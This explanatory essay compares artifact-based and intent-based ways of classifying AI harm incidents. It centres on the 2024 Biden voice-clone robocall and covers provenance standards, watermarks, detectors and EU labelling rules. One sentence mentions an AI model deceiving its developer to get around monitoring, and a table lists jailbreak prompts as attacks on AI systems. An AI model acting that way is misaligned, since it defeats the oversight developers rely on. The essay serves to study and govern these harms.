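# Classifying AI harms by what the output is or by what the actor intended

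## Two ways to sort AI harms, and what the sorting is for

Researchers, regulators and companies keep records of harms that AI systems cause or help people cause, such as a fraudulent phone call that uses a cloned voice, a wrongful arrest after a bad face match, or dangerous advice from a chatbot. Learning from thousands of these records requires sorting them, and there is more than one sensible way to do that.

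An *artifact-based classification* sorts harms by properties of the output, such as whether a recording is synthetic or an image shows a real person, regardless of who made it or why. An *intent-based classification* sorts them by the aim of the person, organisation or AI system that caused the harm, so it groups fraud with fraud and satire with satire, however each piece was made. A third kind, *harm-based classification*, sorts them by the damage done or threatened, such as lost money, a damaged reputation or an infringed right. These classifications usually sort *incidents*, meaning reported events in which an AI system played a part in harm or near-harm.

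The three often lead to compatible answers. They are easier to tell apart when the answers conflict, and one of the best-documented examples is from January 2024.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of likely voters got a phone call from what sounded like President Biden. The voice used his catchphrase, "malarkey", and told them to "save your vote for the November election", though voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, investigated the calls. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script, paid an acquaintance $150 to clone Biden's voice with software from the company ElevenLabs, and had a calling firm place 9,581 calls. He also had the firm falsify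 the caller ID, so the calls seemed to come from a former state party chair who was then running a campaign to get voters to write Biden's name on the ballot.

Classified by output, the recording is synthetic audio of a real person. Prosecutors argued that the intent was voter suppression, but Kramer told the jury he wanted to send a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reported that he recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year." On his account, the recording would be classified by intent as a demonstration or stunt, and he compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws.

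The evidence is mixed. Kramer told investigators that he picked that phone number partly because its owner had contacts in the media, as someone seeking publicity might. But when the first news stories appeared, he texted a link and "shhhhhhh" to the man who had made the recording, and he kept quiet for weeks, until that man went to the press.

The official outcomes don't settle the question either. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The commission started with a base of $1,000 a call, doubled it because it judged the misconduct intentional, egregious and substantially harmful, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had verified. Kramer had broken the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The commission noted that a violation does not depend on the content of the call,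 although a cloned voice may be further evidence of intent. Lingo Telecom, a company that carried the calls, settled separately for $1 million.

New Hampshire's criminal case had the opposite outcome. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. By the time of the trial he faced 11 of each, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), and in June 2025 the jury acquitted him of all 22. The jury gave no reasons, so the verdict doesn't establish that he meant well. The legal defence that Ramer describes relied on other points: that the national party had not sanctioned the primary, so the suppression law did not apply; that the message never gave Biden's name; and that Biden was not a declared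 candidate.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group, then sued Kramer in civil court. He never appeared, and in November 2025 a federal judge approved a default judgment against him in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). A default judgment does not test anyone's account of the defendant's motives. The League won on all four of its claims, under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political messages. The court awarded each voter $7,500 and barred Kramer from making similar calls nationwide. The Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* reports that he said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC.

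A regulator, a jury and a court have all dealt with the same phone calls, and Kramer's ultimate aim is still unresolved. The FCC didn't need to resolve it, because it found that he wanted listeners to believe Biden was speaking and to skip the primary, and that was enough. It didn't even have to show that any voter had stayed home.

Anyone building an intent-based classification must make a similar choice. "Aim" can mean the immediate aim (deceive these voters) or the purpose behind it (warn the country, or help a rival candidate). The robocall is plainly voter suppression under the first reading, given the FCC's findings, but its classification under the second is disputed and will probably remain so. Two careful coders could both read the record correctly and still disagree because nobody had told them which kind of aim to write down.

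### Origin and content

"The output" needs splitting too, because people use the phrase for two kinds of property. An *origin property* is how an output came about: AI generated it, someone altered it with AI, someone edited it by other means, or nobody altered it. A *content property* is what the output shows, says or enables, such as a real person's likeness or usable instructions for making a weapon.

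The robocall's origin is AI generation, except for the last sentence, which gave listeners a number to call to get off the list. The calling firm had added that sentence, and it was not in the cloned voice. The call's content is a sitting president's voice and a misleading suggestion about how voting works.

Origin and content can vary separately. If Kramer had hired a good impressionist, the recording would have used the same words and misled voters just as much, but it would not belong in a database of AI harms. If Biden's own campaign had used the voice clone, with his permission, to remind supporters of the date, the origin would have been the same but the content would have been harmless. Someone who objects to the robocall "because it was a deepfake" (realistic media, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen) could be objecting to the use of AI or to the words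 falsely attributed to the president, and the two objections lead to different rules.

A real case from 2020 resembles the impressionist one. Two conservative hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, were behind robocalls to tens of thousands of voters in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that people who voted by mail could face arrest and debt collection. The calls did not use AI voice cloning. Wohl and Burkman were fined about $5.1 million, according to the Associated Press' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an amount close to Kramer's fine. Classifying by intent groups the two schemes together, while classifying by origin separates them.

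Rules tend to target one property or the other. The impersonation offence in the New Hampshire General Court's *Title LXIII* applies to anyone who, during a phone call, "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". This is a content rule because its wording doesn't cover how the caller produced the voice or why. In February 2024, soon after the robocall, the FCC confirmed that an existing restriction on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" extends to AI-cloned voices. This is an origin rule, and it applies to honest callers as well as dishonest ones. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked for a waiver for political calls, arguing among other things that campaigns could then reach voters in more languages. The commission was considering the request in October 2026.

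The $6 million fine rests entirely on the false caller ID, which no AI system produced. A record that described only the recording would leave out the fact that mattered most to the regulator.

### What a classification has to do

How good a classification scheme is depends on what it is used for. Such schemes have at least four uses, and a scheme that suits one may not suit another.

Counting AI harms requires codes that a coder can assign to nearly every record from the information in it, and that another coder would assign the same way. Intent is hard to code because evidence of it comes late. On the morning after the robocall, reporters could already describe the content, and NBC News had tentatively described its origin, calling the audio an apparent imitation or digital manipulation. It took about a month for the name of the man behind it to become public. Yet a count by origin is easy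 to misread. Looking back on the 2024 US campaign for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, found that many of the viral fakes were "cheap fakes", real footage deceptively edited without AI. Meanwhile, most entries in one academic database of political deepfakes were satire. A tally of AI-made political media therefore includes many jokes and misses many deceptions, so it may be a poor measure of attempts to fool voters even if it counts AI-made media accurately.

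To predict severity (how bad a harm is on some stated scale, as distinct from how likely it is), a classification has to group cases that turn out similarly badly. Finding out whether sorting by origin, content or intent does this requires severity scores for a large set of incidents. Intuition is not a reliable guide. The robocall used new technology in what looked like an attack on an election, yet the state's top election official thought it unlikely to affect the result. How many people a fake reaches, and when, could easily matter more than its origin or its author's aim.

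A category used to choose a countermeasure should point to something that somebody can do. Lingo's settlement required stricter caller ID authentication and better checks on who its customers are. Those measures hinder a saboteur and a self-appointed whistleblower alike, so motive hardly matters. It also hardly matters for a rule based on content. During the 2024 campaign, OpenAI prevented users from generating images of real people, and it did not have to work out why each user was asking. But deterrence requires a person to deter, so it matters a great deal what that person wanted and whether a fine would change it.

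An artifact-based classification cannot establish who is to blame. The recording involved the consultant who ordered it, the acquaintance who made it, and the firms that sent it. Kramer, the consultant, said the maker had no idea how Kramer was going to use the audio. If so, the two men contributed to the same output with different aims, and nothing in the sound file distinguishes them. Each intent code must therefore be tied to a particular party, and a single incident may need more than one code.

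### The incident databases

Much of the data comes from three public collections. The AI Incident Database archives reports of AI harms and near-harms from the press and the public. By March 2026 it held 1,366 distinct incidents and 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects and classifies news stories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database using separate taxonomies for causes and risk domains.

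The databases classify the robocall differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 628* has machine-assigned codes from the MIT taxonomies: a human cause, after deployment, "intentional", in the domain of "malicious actors & misuse". The "intentional" code fits Kramer's story just as well as the prosecutors'. The OECD's *AI-Generated Biden Deepfake Robocalls Used to Suppress Voter Turnout in New Hampshire* (2024) lists three harm types (public interest, human or fundamental rights, and reputational) and the system's task, content generation. A researcher who wanted only deliberate acts could filter for them with the first set of codes, but with the second would have to read the summaries, since Kramer's purpose appears only there.

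*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the mismatch by distinguishing taxonomies that classify why an incident occurred from those that classify what harm it did. The first group includes MIT's causal taxonomy and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which records what a system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. The paper places MIT's domain taxonomy in the second group, along with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's harm framework, which separates tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm.

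Intent-based classification clearly belongs on the "why" side. Artifact-based classification is harder to place, because an origin property is part of how the harm came about, while a content property often suggests what the harm will be. The line is also less clear in practice. MIT's domain taxonomy is supposed to classify harms, yet it has one domain for misinformation and another for malicious actors. The robocall fits both. The machine classified it under malicious actors, but a coder who believed Kramer might well have chosen misinformation.

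Law also mixes the approaches. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act sets its reporting deadlines by type of harm: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 otherwise. That seems sensible, because a company can usually see what has broken long before it learns who, if anyone, wanted it broken. California's SB 53 covers some events that cause no damage, including an AI model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Such an event is classified by what the AI system was doing and to whom, and the system's output might look ordinary.

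Sidhu and colleagues see no problem with having several taxonomies, because they answer different questions and one database can host several. Conflicting *definitions* of an incident do cause friction, because a definition determines who must report what. This is right as far as it goes, but every extra taxonomy adds work, and most of that work doesn't get done. None of the taxonomies hosted by the AI Incident Database covers the full collection. Krawczyk and colleagues found that only the basic fields appear in nearly every record: title, description, date, alleged deployer, harmed parties, and the system implicated. Even these can be out of date. The robocall's entry still lists the developer and deployer as "Unknown", although its description names Kramer and the man he hired. There is no basic field for the actor's aim or for the output's origin or content, so anyone who wants this information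 for the whole collection has to extract it from the descriptions.

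## Recording what the output is

Anyone adding those missing fields must first decide what counts as one output. A post can put a false caption under a genuine photograph, so the photograph and the post may need different codes. Coding the whole item as people encountered it usually works best, with separate codes for any parts that were made differently. The New Hampshire robocall has two such parts, because its last sentence was not in the cloned voice.

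### Six fields

| Field | What the coder records | The robocall |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Text, image, audio, video, or something else, such as program code or a decision | Audio |
| Origin | Generated by AI, altered with AI, edited by other means, unaltered, or unknown, plus the evidence for the code | Generated by AI, except the last sentence; the evidence is the FCC's investigation |
| Extent of alteration | How much changed and, separately, whether the meaning changed | Does not apply: the cloned speech was new, not an edit of an old recording |
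| Real person | An identifiable person, a realistic invented one, or nobody | President Biden |
| Presented as real | Whether the people who met the item would take it for authentic | Yes |
| What it enables | What a recipient could now do that was hard before | Very little: the call did harm by being believed |

The European Commission (2026) had to define several of these terms for its guidelines on Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to mark or label some AI-generated content. The guidelines count text, image, audio and video as media, but not program code or an AI agent's actions, such as requests to websites. That scope suits a law about deception, but an incident database needs one or two more categories, because a wrongful arrest can begin with a face recognition system's list of possible matches, which is not media.

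A coder recording the extent of alteration should record both how much of the item changed and whether its meaning changed. Someone can replace the whole sky in a holiday photo without misleading anybody, or reverse a politician's position by deleting the word "not". The Commission's guidelines focus mainly on meaning. An edit stops being "standard editing" when it changes the content in a material way that affects "meaning, style or intent". Software can often measure the amount of change, but judging whether the meaning changed requires an understanding of the subject.

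The Commission's definition of a deepfake is too broad for a database's real-person field. It includes people and events that could plausibly exist, because a realistic invented person can also be used to deceive. A database should code invented people separately because they have no reputation to damage, although anyone deceived may still lose money.

To decide whether an item is presented as real, the coder looks at the setting and the likely audience. The Commission's test is explicitly objective and requires no intention to deceive. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake under this test, but a realistic synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating the staff is, even if the company meant well. The Commission doesn't expect a deepfake's publisher to consider sharing beyond the foreseeable audience, but a database coder should, because reposting an obvious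 joke without its context presents it as real, and the repost may have caused the harm.

What an output enables matters most for text and code, such as weapon-making instructions or working malware. Judging this takes expertise, and knowing whether AI produced the output hardly helps, because a working recipe is as dangerous from a textbook as from a chatbot. The European marking rules were not meant to assess what an output enables, and they exempt source code, so AI-written malware needs no mark.

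### A vocabulary for origin

Coders don't have to invent their own origin codes. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, maintains a list of values that software can write into a media file. The list began as a way to record how someone had scanned a picture into a computer, which is why it still has values for film negatives. These are the values from IPTC's *Digital Source Type* that matter most for AI harms:

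| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A camera or recorder captured it from real life |
| computationalCapture | A device merged several frames into one without generative AI, as phone cameras commonly do |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm modified it without changing the main content, for example by reducing noise |
| humanEdits | People edited it with non-generative tools |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone edited it using generative AI, for example to fill in a region or extend the frame |
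| compositeSynthetic | It mixes several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI created it |

When IPTC proposed most of these terms, it explained that they describe only how a media object was created, not the intent of the user or the machine. It left out the word "deepfake" for that reason.

The values overlap. A photograph with one AI-filled region fits compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, but it also fits compositeSynthetic, which is defined as a mix with a generative element. IPTC added the narrower value in 2023 because the broader one was not always specific enough, according to its *New Digital Source Type term added to support inpainting*. Two careful coders could still choose differently, so a project needs a tie-breaking rule, such as "use the most specific value that fits".

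The definitions also change. In September 2024 IPTC retired "minor human edits" in favour of a value for any human editing with non-generative tools. This shifted the criterion from how much a person had changed to what kind of tool they used. Anyone comparing records from before and after that date has to allow for the difference.

### How coders establish origin

IPTC's values can sit in ordinary metadata, which anyone with the right software can rewrite. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard that makes such changes easier to detect. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a manifest, a set of statements about the file that can include an IPTC value. It also computes a short fingerprint from the file's contents and signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. When software later opens the file, it recomputes the fingerprint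 and checks the signature. The fingerprints won't match if somebody has changed the picture without recording the change.

Changing this provenance data leaves a trace, but deleting it or taking a screenshot leaves a file with no record. "Tamperproof", the term used by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is therefore too strong. A valid signature also shows only who vouched for the statements in the record. If someone points a C2PA camera at a screen playing a deepfake, the camera will correctly sign the result as a capture.

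Watermarks are patterns embedded in the pixels, sound or words, so they survive some of the processing that destroys metadata. But each developer has its own watermark, and fact-checkers currently have to try each company's detector in turn (IPTC, 2026). A negative result from one company therefore rules out very little. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the EU's code on marking AI content, also warns that a watermark built into a model anyone can download has limited security, because the key has to ship with the model.

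Forensic detectors work without a deliberate mark, either by looking for statistical traces left by the generator or by using a model trained to tell AI images from authentic ones. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that these detectors are not yet considered reliable enough and that there are no common benchmarks for marking and detection. Companies will at first rely on their own internal tests. An error rate measured on one company's test images may not hold for the compressed, cropped and reposted files in an incident database, and rates from different companies are hard to compare.

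When AI content is rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI images and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 images are made by AI, it flags 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of its flags are mistakes. If only 10 are made by AI, it flags 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly, so most of its flags are mistakes.

Someone who needs only a total can correct for this. Let *s* be the share of AI images that the detector catches, *f* the share of other images that it wrongly flags, and *q* the share of the whole collection that it flags. The true share of AI images is then

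*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With 100 AI images in 1,000, the detector flags 13.5% of the collection, and the formula gives the correct share, (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. The formula doesn't identify which records are wrongly coded, and it needs values of *s* and *f* from similar material. A database team can estimate these values by running the detector on a sample of files of known origin.

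Platforms also ask people to disclose AI-generated content when they post it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, reviewed platform policies as of March 2025. YouTube required creators to disclose realistic content that they had meaningfully altered or synthesised, TikTok had a similar rule, and Meta's covered realistic video and audio. Self-disclosure probably works well for hobbyists and advertisers, who have accounts to protect. It works worst for people trying to deceive, so a count based on disclosures will probably understate deception more than it understates AI use.

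The remaining method is looking and listening, which can lead people to doubt genuine material or believe fakes. When President Biden announced in July 2024 that he was ending his campaign, conspiracy theories spread about whether the signature on his genuine letter was authentic. A day later, a deepfake of him cursing at his opponents circulated with a fake PBS NewsHour label. PBS helped to settle the matter by stating publicly that it did not condone such alterations. Investigation and testimony are often better evidence than anything in the file, and they established the origin of the robocall.

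Coders should always record the evidence for what they enter in the origin field: signed provenance data, a watermark, a detector score, a disclosure, an investigation, or their own impression. They should record a file with no marks as "unknown" rather than "unaltered".

### The EU's categories

The EU has tried to make all this routine. The final version of its voluntary code came out on 10 June 2026, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have since assessed it as adequate. The duties behind the code are legally binding. Since 2 August, organisations that use AI professionally have had to label deepfakes. The duty to mark output in machine-readable form began the same day for new AI systems and on 2 December for those already on the market.

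Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, reports that, under the code, AI developers should normally use at least two layers of marking, because no single technique is good enough. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Developers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, which should end the need to try them one by one.

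The first draft of the code would also have sorted labelled content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) announced that the drafters had removed these categories. The final code doesn't require the distinction either, but it offers three optional icons: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for content that AI has partly modified.

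The boundary between the two categories has shifted. The first draft listed "AI rewriting or summarising human-created text" as AI-assisted. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's guide to the icons, gives AI-generated news summaries as an example of *fully* AI-generated text. Both classifications are defensible, since every word of a summary may be new while all of its facts come from a human reporter. If the people designing the categories placed such similar cases on opposite sides, ordinary coders will too, unless a codebook specifies whether to classify text by its wording or by the source of its facts.

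### "Made with AI"

A single yes-or-no label for AI origin doesn't show how much of an image AI produced. In April 2024, Meta announced that it would put "Made with AI" on photos created with AI tools. Within months, users were objecting that the label appeared on photos with insignificant edits, according to *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024). One trigger was a generative fill tool that people used for small edits such as extending a background. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" and suggested that it would take the amount of AI editing into account.

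These photos had been through a generative tool, so the signal was not exactly false, but "Made with AI" suggests that AI made the photo. IPTC had introduced its separate value for generative edits nine months earlier, so the vocabulary for a more accurate label already existed. Leibowicz doesn't say how many photos were affected, so the episode is good evidence that this kind of error happens, but not of how common it is.

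Leibowicz, who heads work on media integrity at the non-profit Partnership on AI, also doubts that the amount of editing is the right test. AI might have supplied only one word in the fake PBS video, but if that word was a profanity, it could still have misrepresented Biden's temperament. Extending a background can change far more of the file without misleading anyone.

### Four hard cases

Phones may use AI by default to merge frames and clean up the result, so "altered with AI", read literally, could cover a large share of phone photos. IPTC avoids this by labelling such photos computationalCapture, provided that the AI is not generative. The Commission likewise treats noise reduction, sharpening and minor colour correction as standard editing. A sensible codebook would therefore count such photos as unaltered. The rule is harder to apply if a phone uses a generative model to add detail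 that the lens missed. The photo then belongs with the generative edits, but the owner and the coder may not know that unless the phone records it.

When someone removes an object from a real photo, IPTC's value is compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia if they used a generative tool and humanEdits if they painted the object out by hand, even if the two pictures look identical. The Commission requires a mark when removing an object with AI changes the meaning and substance of the picture. Its guidelines suggest that removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor to create a deepfake, but they are stricter about journalistic images. Using AI to remove a litter bin gets the same origin code as using it to remove a gun from someone's hand, and only the field for changed meaning distinguishes the two edits.

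*AI-translated speech in the speaker's own voice.* The Commission exempts AI translations of text from marking but requires a mark for realistic synthetic speech in a specific person's voice. The voice rule seems the better fit for a dubbed speech because the soundtrack is new audio of a real person, so even an accurate dub should carry a mark. Whether the dub is also a deepfake depends on the audience, since viewers who don't know it is a dub may believe the speaker is fluent in the language. The simplest solution is to code the pictures as captured or altered, code the sound as generated, and note whether the translation is accurate.

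*A true video with a false caption.* If someone posts real footage of an old riot as if it had happened yesterday, the IPTC value is digitalCapture, any C2PA signature is valid, and no European rule on AI marking applies. YouTube might add its "Captured with a camera" notice, which would be correct but might make the lie more convincing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect: people found false claims with human-made images more credible when AI images carried labels. The riot video is a cheapfake, even though nobody edited the footage. Recording that it is "presented as real" is not enough to catch this, because the video is real. A coder has to treat the caption as part of the output and record that the caption is false.

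### How objective the codes are

Artifact-based codes are understandably appealing because they seem to describe something anyone can observe, software can assign many of them, and nobody has to guess what the actor intended.

Observability is a stronger reason to record an output's content than its origin. Anyone who recognises Biden's voice can hear that the robocall imitates it, but a coder has to infer how the recording was made from marks that may be missing or from somebody's testimony. Origin codes can therefore depend on an investigation, as intent codes can, even though they may look more technical.

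Software can read provenance data on millions of files, whereas fact-checking takes people and time. Google Search, for example, has been able to read the IPTC value for generative edits since July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024). But software can most easily detect whether a tool left a mark. Judging whether an edit changed the meaning or would fool an audience is harder and still depends on the case.

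Coders can mostly record what an output is without judging intent. They can assign every IPTC value without knowing why anyone made the file, and the Commission's deepfake test doesn't depend on whether the maker wanted to deceive. Some EU rules do depend on purpose. The rule for AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public, and the labelling rules are lighter for satire, which the guidelines define as work *intended* to criticise through humour. But the guidelines also require the satire to be evident to the audience, so a coder can usually judge it from the work and its setting.

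A longer-term worry is that nearly all media will soon have passed through some AI tool. A code that is the same for almost every record can't separate the records, and information theory puts a number on this. If a share *p* of items carry the code "AI used", the most that the code can reveal about anything else, including severity, is its entropy:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

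*H* is 1 bit when half of all items carry the code and about 0.29 bits when 95% do. This is the most information the code can provide, and it may provide much less.

A plain "AI used" flag will probably become less useful as AI tools spread. More detailed codes should stay useful for longer, because a wholly invented scene will still differ from a brightened photograph even when both involved AI. Proof that a camera captured something may even become more informative as it becomes rarer. A database should therefore store the detailed code and the evidence for it, since users can derive an "AI used" flag from those but can't recover the details from the flag alone.

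## Recording what the actor wanted

A coder who records intent has to judge the actor's state of mind, usually from news reports and without having spoken to them. The judgement is easier to check if the coder records separately who the actor was, what the actor was trying to do, what the evidence is, and how confident the coder is.

### Actor, aim, evidence, confidence

At least two people in the New Hampshire robocall need records of their own:

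| Field | Steve Kramer | The man who cloned the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Ordered the calls | Made the recording |
| Immediate aim | Make voters believe that Biden was telling them to skip the primary | Complete a $150 job |
| Further purpose | Disputed: suppress votes, or warn the country about AI | Unknown |
| Evidence | The FCC's investigation, his testimony and his text messages | Kramer's statement that the man didn't know how Kramer would use the audio |
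| Confidence | High for the immediate aim, low for the further purpose | Low, because it depends on one person's word |

Coders can easily attribute an aim to the wrong party. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors about AI risks. In one incident, hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, so a coder who took the actor from that field could attribute the hackers' aim to Meta.

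Allmendinger and colleagues wrote their codebook as instructions for a language model. The model records whether someone used the AI system in an incident for its intended purpose or misused it, and whether any misuse was by the deployer, a user or an outsider such as a fraudster. It must support each code with a word-for-word quotation from the incident's records, and must return "unclear" if the records don't show how anyone used the system.

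Human coders should follow the same rules. But a quotation shows only that somebody attributed an aim to the actor, so the coder should also note who was speaking. In Kramer's case, a coder could easily quote either the prosecutors' account or Kramer's own.

The codebook handles unidentified actors less well. If a campaign, state or named political group spread a political fake, the model classifies it as malicious use. If a single fake spread and nobody knows who made it, the model classifies it as false information, which the codebook defines as content that misled someone "without a person intending to deceive". Someone who fakes a politician's voice and stays anonymous is therefore recorded as having no intent to deceive. The robocall would have been in this category for a month, until Kramer was named, although "unknown" would have been the better code during that time.

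### The MIT intent variable

A language model assigns the AI Incident Database's intent codes, which come from the MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model reads all the reports of an incident, chooses the codes, writes a short justification for each code and rates whether the reports contained enough information.

The variable has three values: intentional, unintentional and other. Its definition on the AI Incident Database is based on whether the harm is "an expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". The definition doesn't specify whose goal or whose expectation counts. A fraudster who clones a voice with a commercial tool expects the harm, but the tool's maker may not. Expecting a harm is also different from wanting it. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people expects some bad answers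 but doesn't want them.

The definition probably works better for its original purpose, sorting the risks described in research papers. A paper usually presents a risk as having one cause, whereas an incident can involve several people who expected different outcomes.

The published counts show the effect of this ambiguity. The AI Incident Database lists 416 intentional incidents, 560 unintentional and 12 other. A separate variable gives the main cause as AI in 699 incidents, a human in 281 and something else in 8. Even if all 289 incidents in the last two groups were intentional, at least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have AI as their main cause. The definition allows two readings of these incidents: some may involve systems that did what their designers wanted, and others may be deepfakes where the model labeled the tool as the cause and the user's intent as the intent.

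"Intentional" doesn't mean "malicious" here either. Only 283 incidents are in the domain for malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 intentional ones are in other domains. Some of those, such as attacks on AI systems, could well be malicious too.

The share of intentional incidents is 42% by the counts above but 51% in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. The two pages may cover different incidents or use different versions of the classifier, so anyone who quotes either figure should name its source.

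### Four grades of intent

Criminal law has long needed something finer than a yes-or-no code. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four grades of fault. Suppose that someone posts a cloned recording of a chief executive announcing that the company is bankrupt, and investors lose money:

| Grade | State of mind | What it might look like here |
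|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted the harm | The poster had bet on the share price falling |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain of the harm, without necessarily wanting it | The poster wanted followers and knew that investors would sell |
| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | The poster was joking, realised that some investors might believe it, and went ahead |
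| Negligence | Should have noticed the risk but didn't | The poster meant to share the joke with friends and never checked who could see it |

The recording is the same in every row, so no classification based on the artifact could tell the rows apart. Under MIT's definition, the first two would probably be intentional and the last unintentional. Recklessness fits neither value well, because a reckless person expects a risk of harm rather than the harm itself.

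A grade also has to refer to a particular harm. By the FCC's findings, Kramer acted with purpose both in deceiving voters and in trying to keep them at home. By his own account, he meant to deceive them, but any lost votes were a side effect, and coders could disagree about which lower grade applied to that harm. A record that gave only "purpose" wouldn't show that the dispute is about whether he meant to keep voters at home.

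The grades need different evidence. Knowledge and recklessness depend on what the actor was aware of, so earlier complaints, internal warnings and test results are important evidence. Negligence requires a standard for what a reasonable person would have noticed, but no evidence of what anyone was thinking. Allmendinger and colleagues tell their coders not to judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question. Applying this understandable caution to every case would remove negligence from the scale. A workable compromise is to record the warnings the actor received and mark whether a finding of negligence came from a court, a regulator or only the coder.

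### Six mechanisms of harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) agrees that intent is a spectrum but treats it as binary because this helps to show whose behaviour a countermeasure has to change. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional, from a review of more than 200 incidents, then tested them on a random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database.

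| Mechanism | Example | Suggested countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer built the system to do harm | "Nudify" apps | Ban unacceptable uses; where society accepts the harm, as in war, set rules for use and give independent bodies power to audit |
| Misuse: a user does harm against the developer's intentions | Hackers writing malware with ChatGPT | Controls on outputs, restricted access to the most capable models, and testing for misuse before release |
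| Attacks on AI systems | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards | Assume that parts of the system will be compromised, and don't let essential outputs depend on one input |
| AI failure: errors, malfunctions or bias | Wrongful arrests after bad face matches | Testing and standards, plus complaint procedures with human review |
| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers kept acting on the results of voice software that had flagged 97% of English tests as suspicious | Controls and alerts that suit human attention spans and reaction times; more research on bias |
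| Integration harm: a working system in the wrong setting | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours | Impact assessments before deployment, with the people affected |

This is more useful than a plain intent code because each mechanism shows who can act. An output filter can't prevent harm from a scheduling program that works as planned. The advice is weaker for human oversight. Hoffmann notes that explaining an AI system's output, a popular remedy, has sometimes made people's biases worse.

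AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders can rarely see which model is behind a harmful system. A fake nude may come from an app built for the purpose or from a general image generator that somebody tricked. Hoffmann called all 48 intentional but could not tell *whose* intention it was. The number of misuse incidents could therefore be up to 48 higher than the confirmed figure, which matters to a developer choosing between better safeguards and a campaign against nudify apps.

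Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is fair to companies whose internal decisions outsiders can't see. But it affects the finding that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms, since some of the incidents counted as unintentional may involve companies that knew about the harm and carried on.

### Tactics and goals

An older study from Google shows how loosely an output's properties are tied to its maker's aim. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. They recorded tactics, which mostly describe what the output was, separately from the actor's main goal. These are some of the combinations:

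| Tactic | Sway opinion | Profit | Scam or fraud | Harassment | Research | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 20 | 2 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Falsifying evidence | 14 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sexual images of adults without consent | 1 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Producing or spreading content at scale | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
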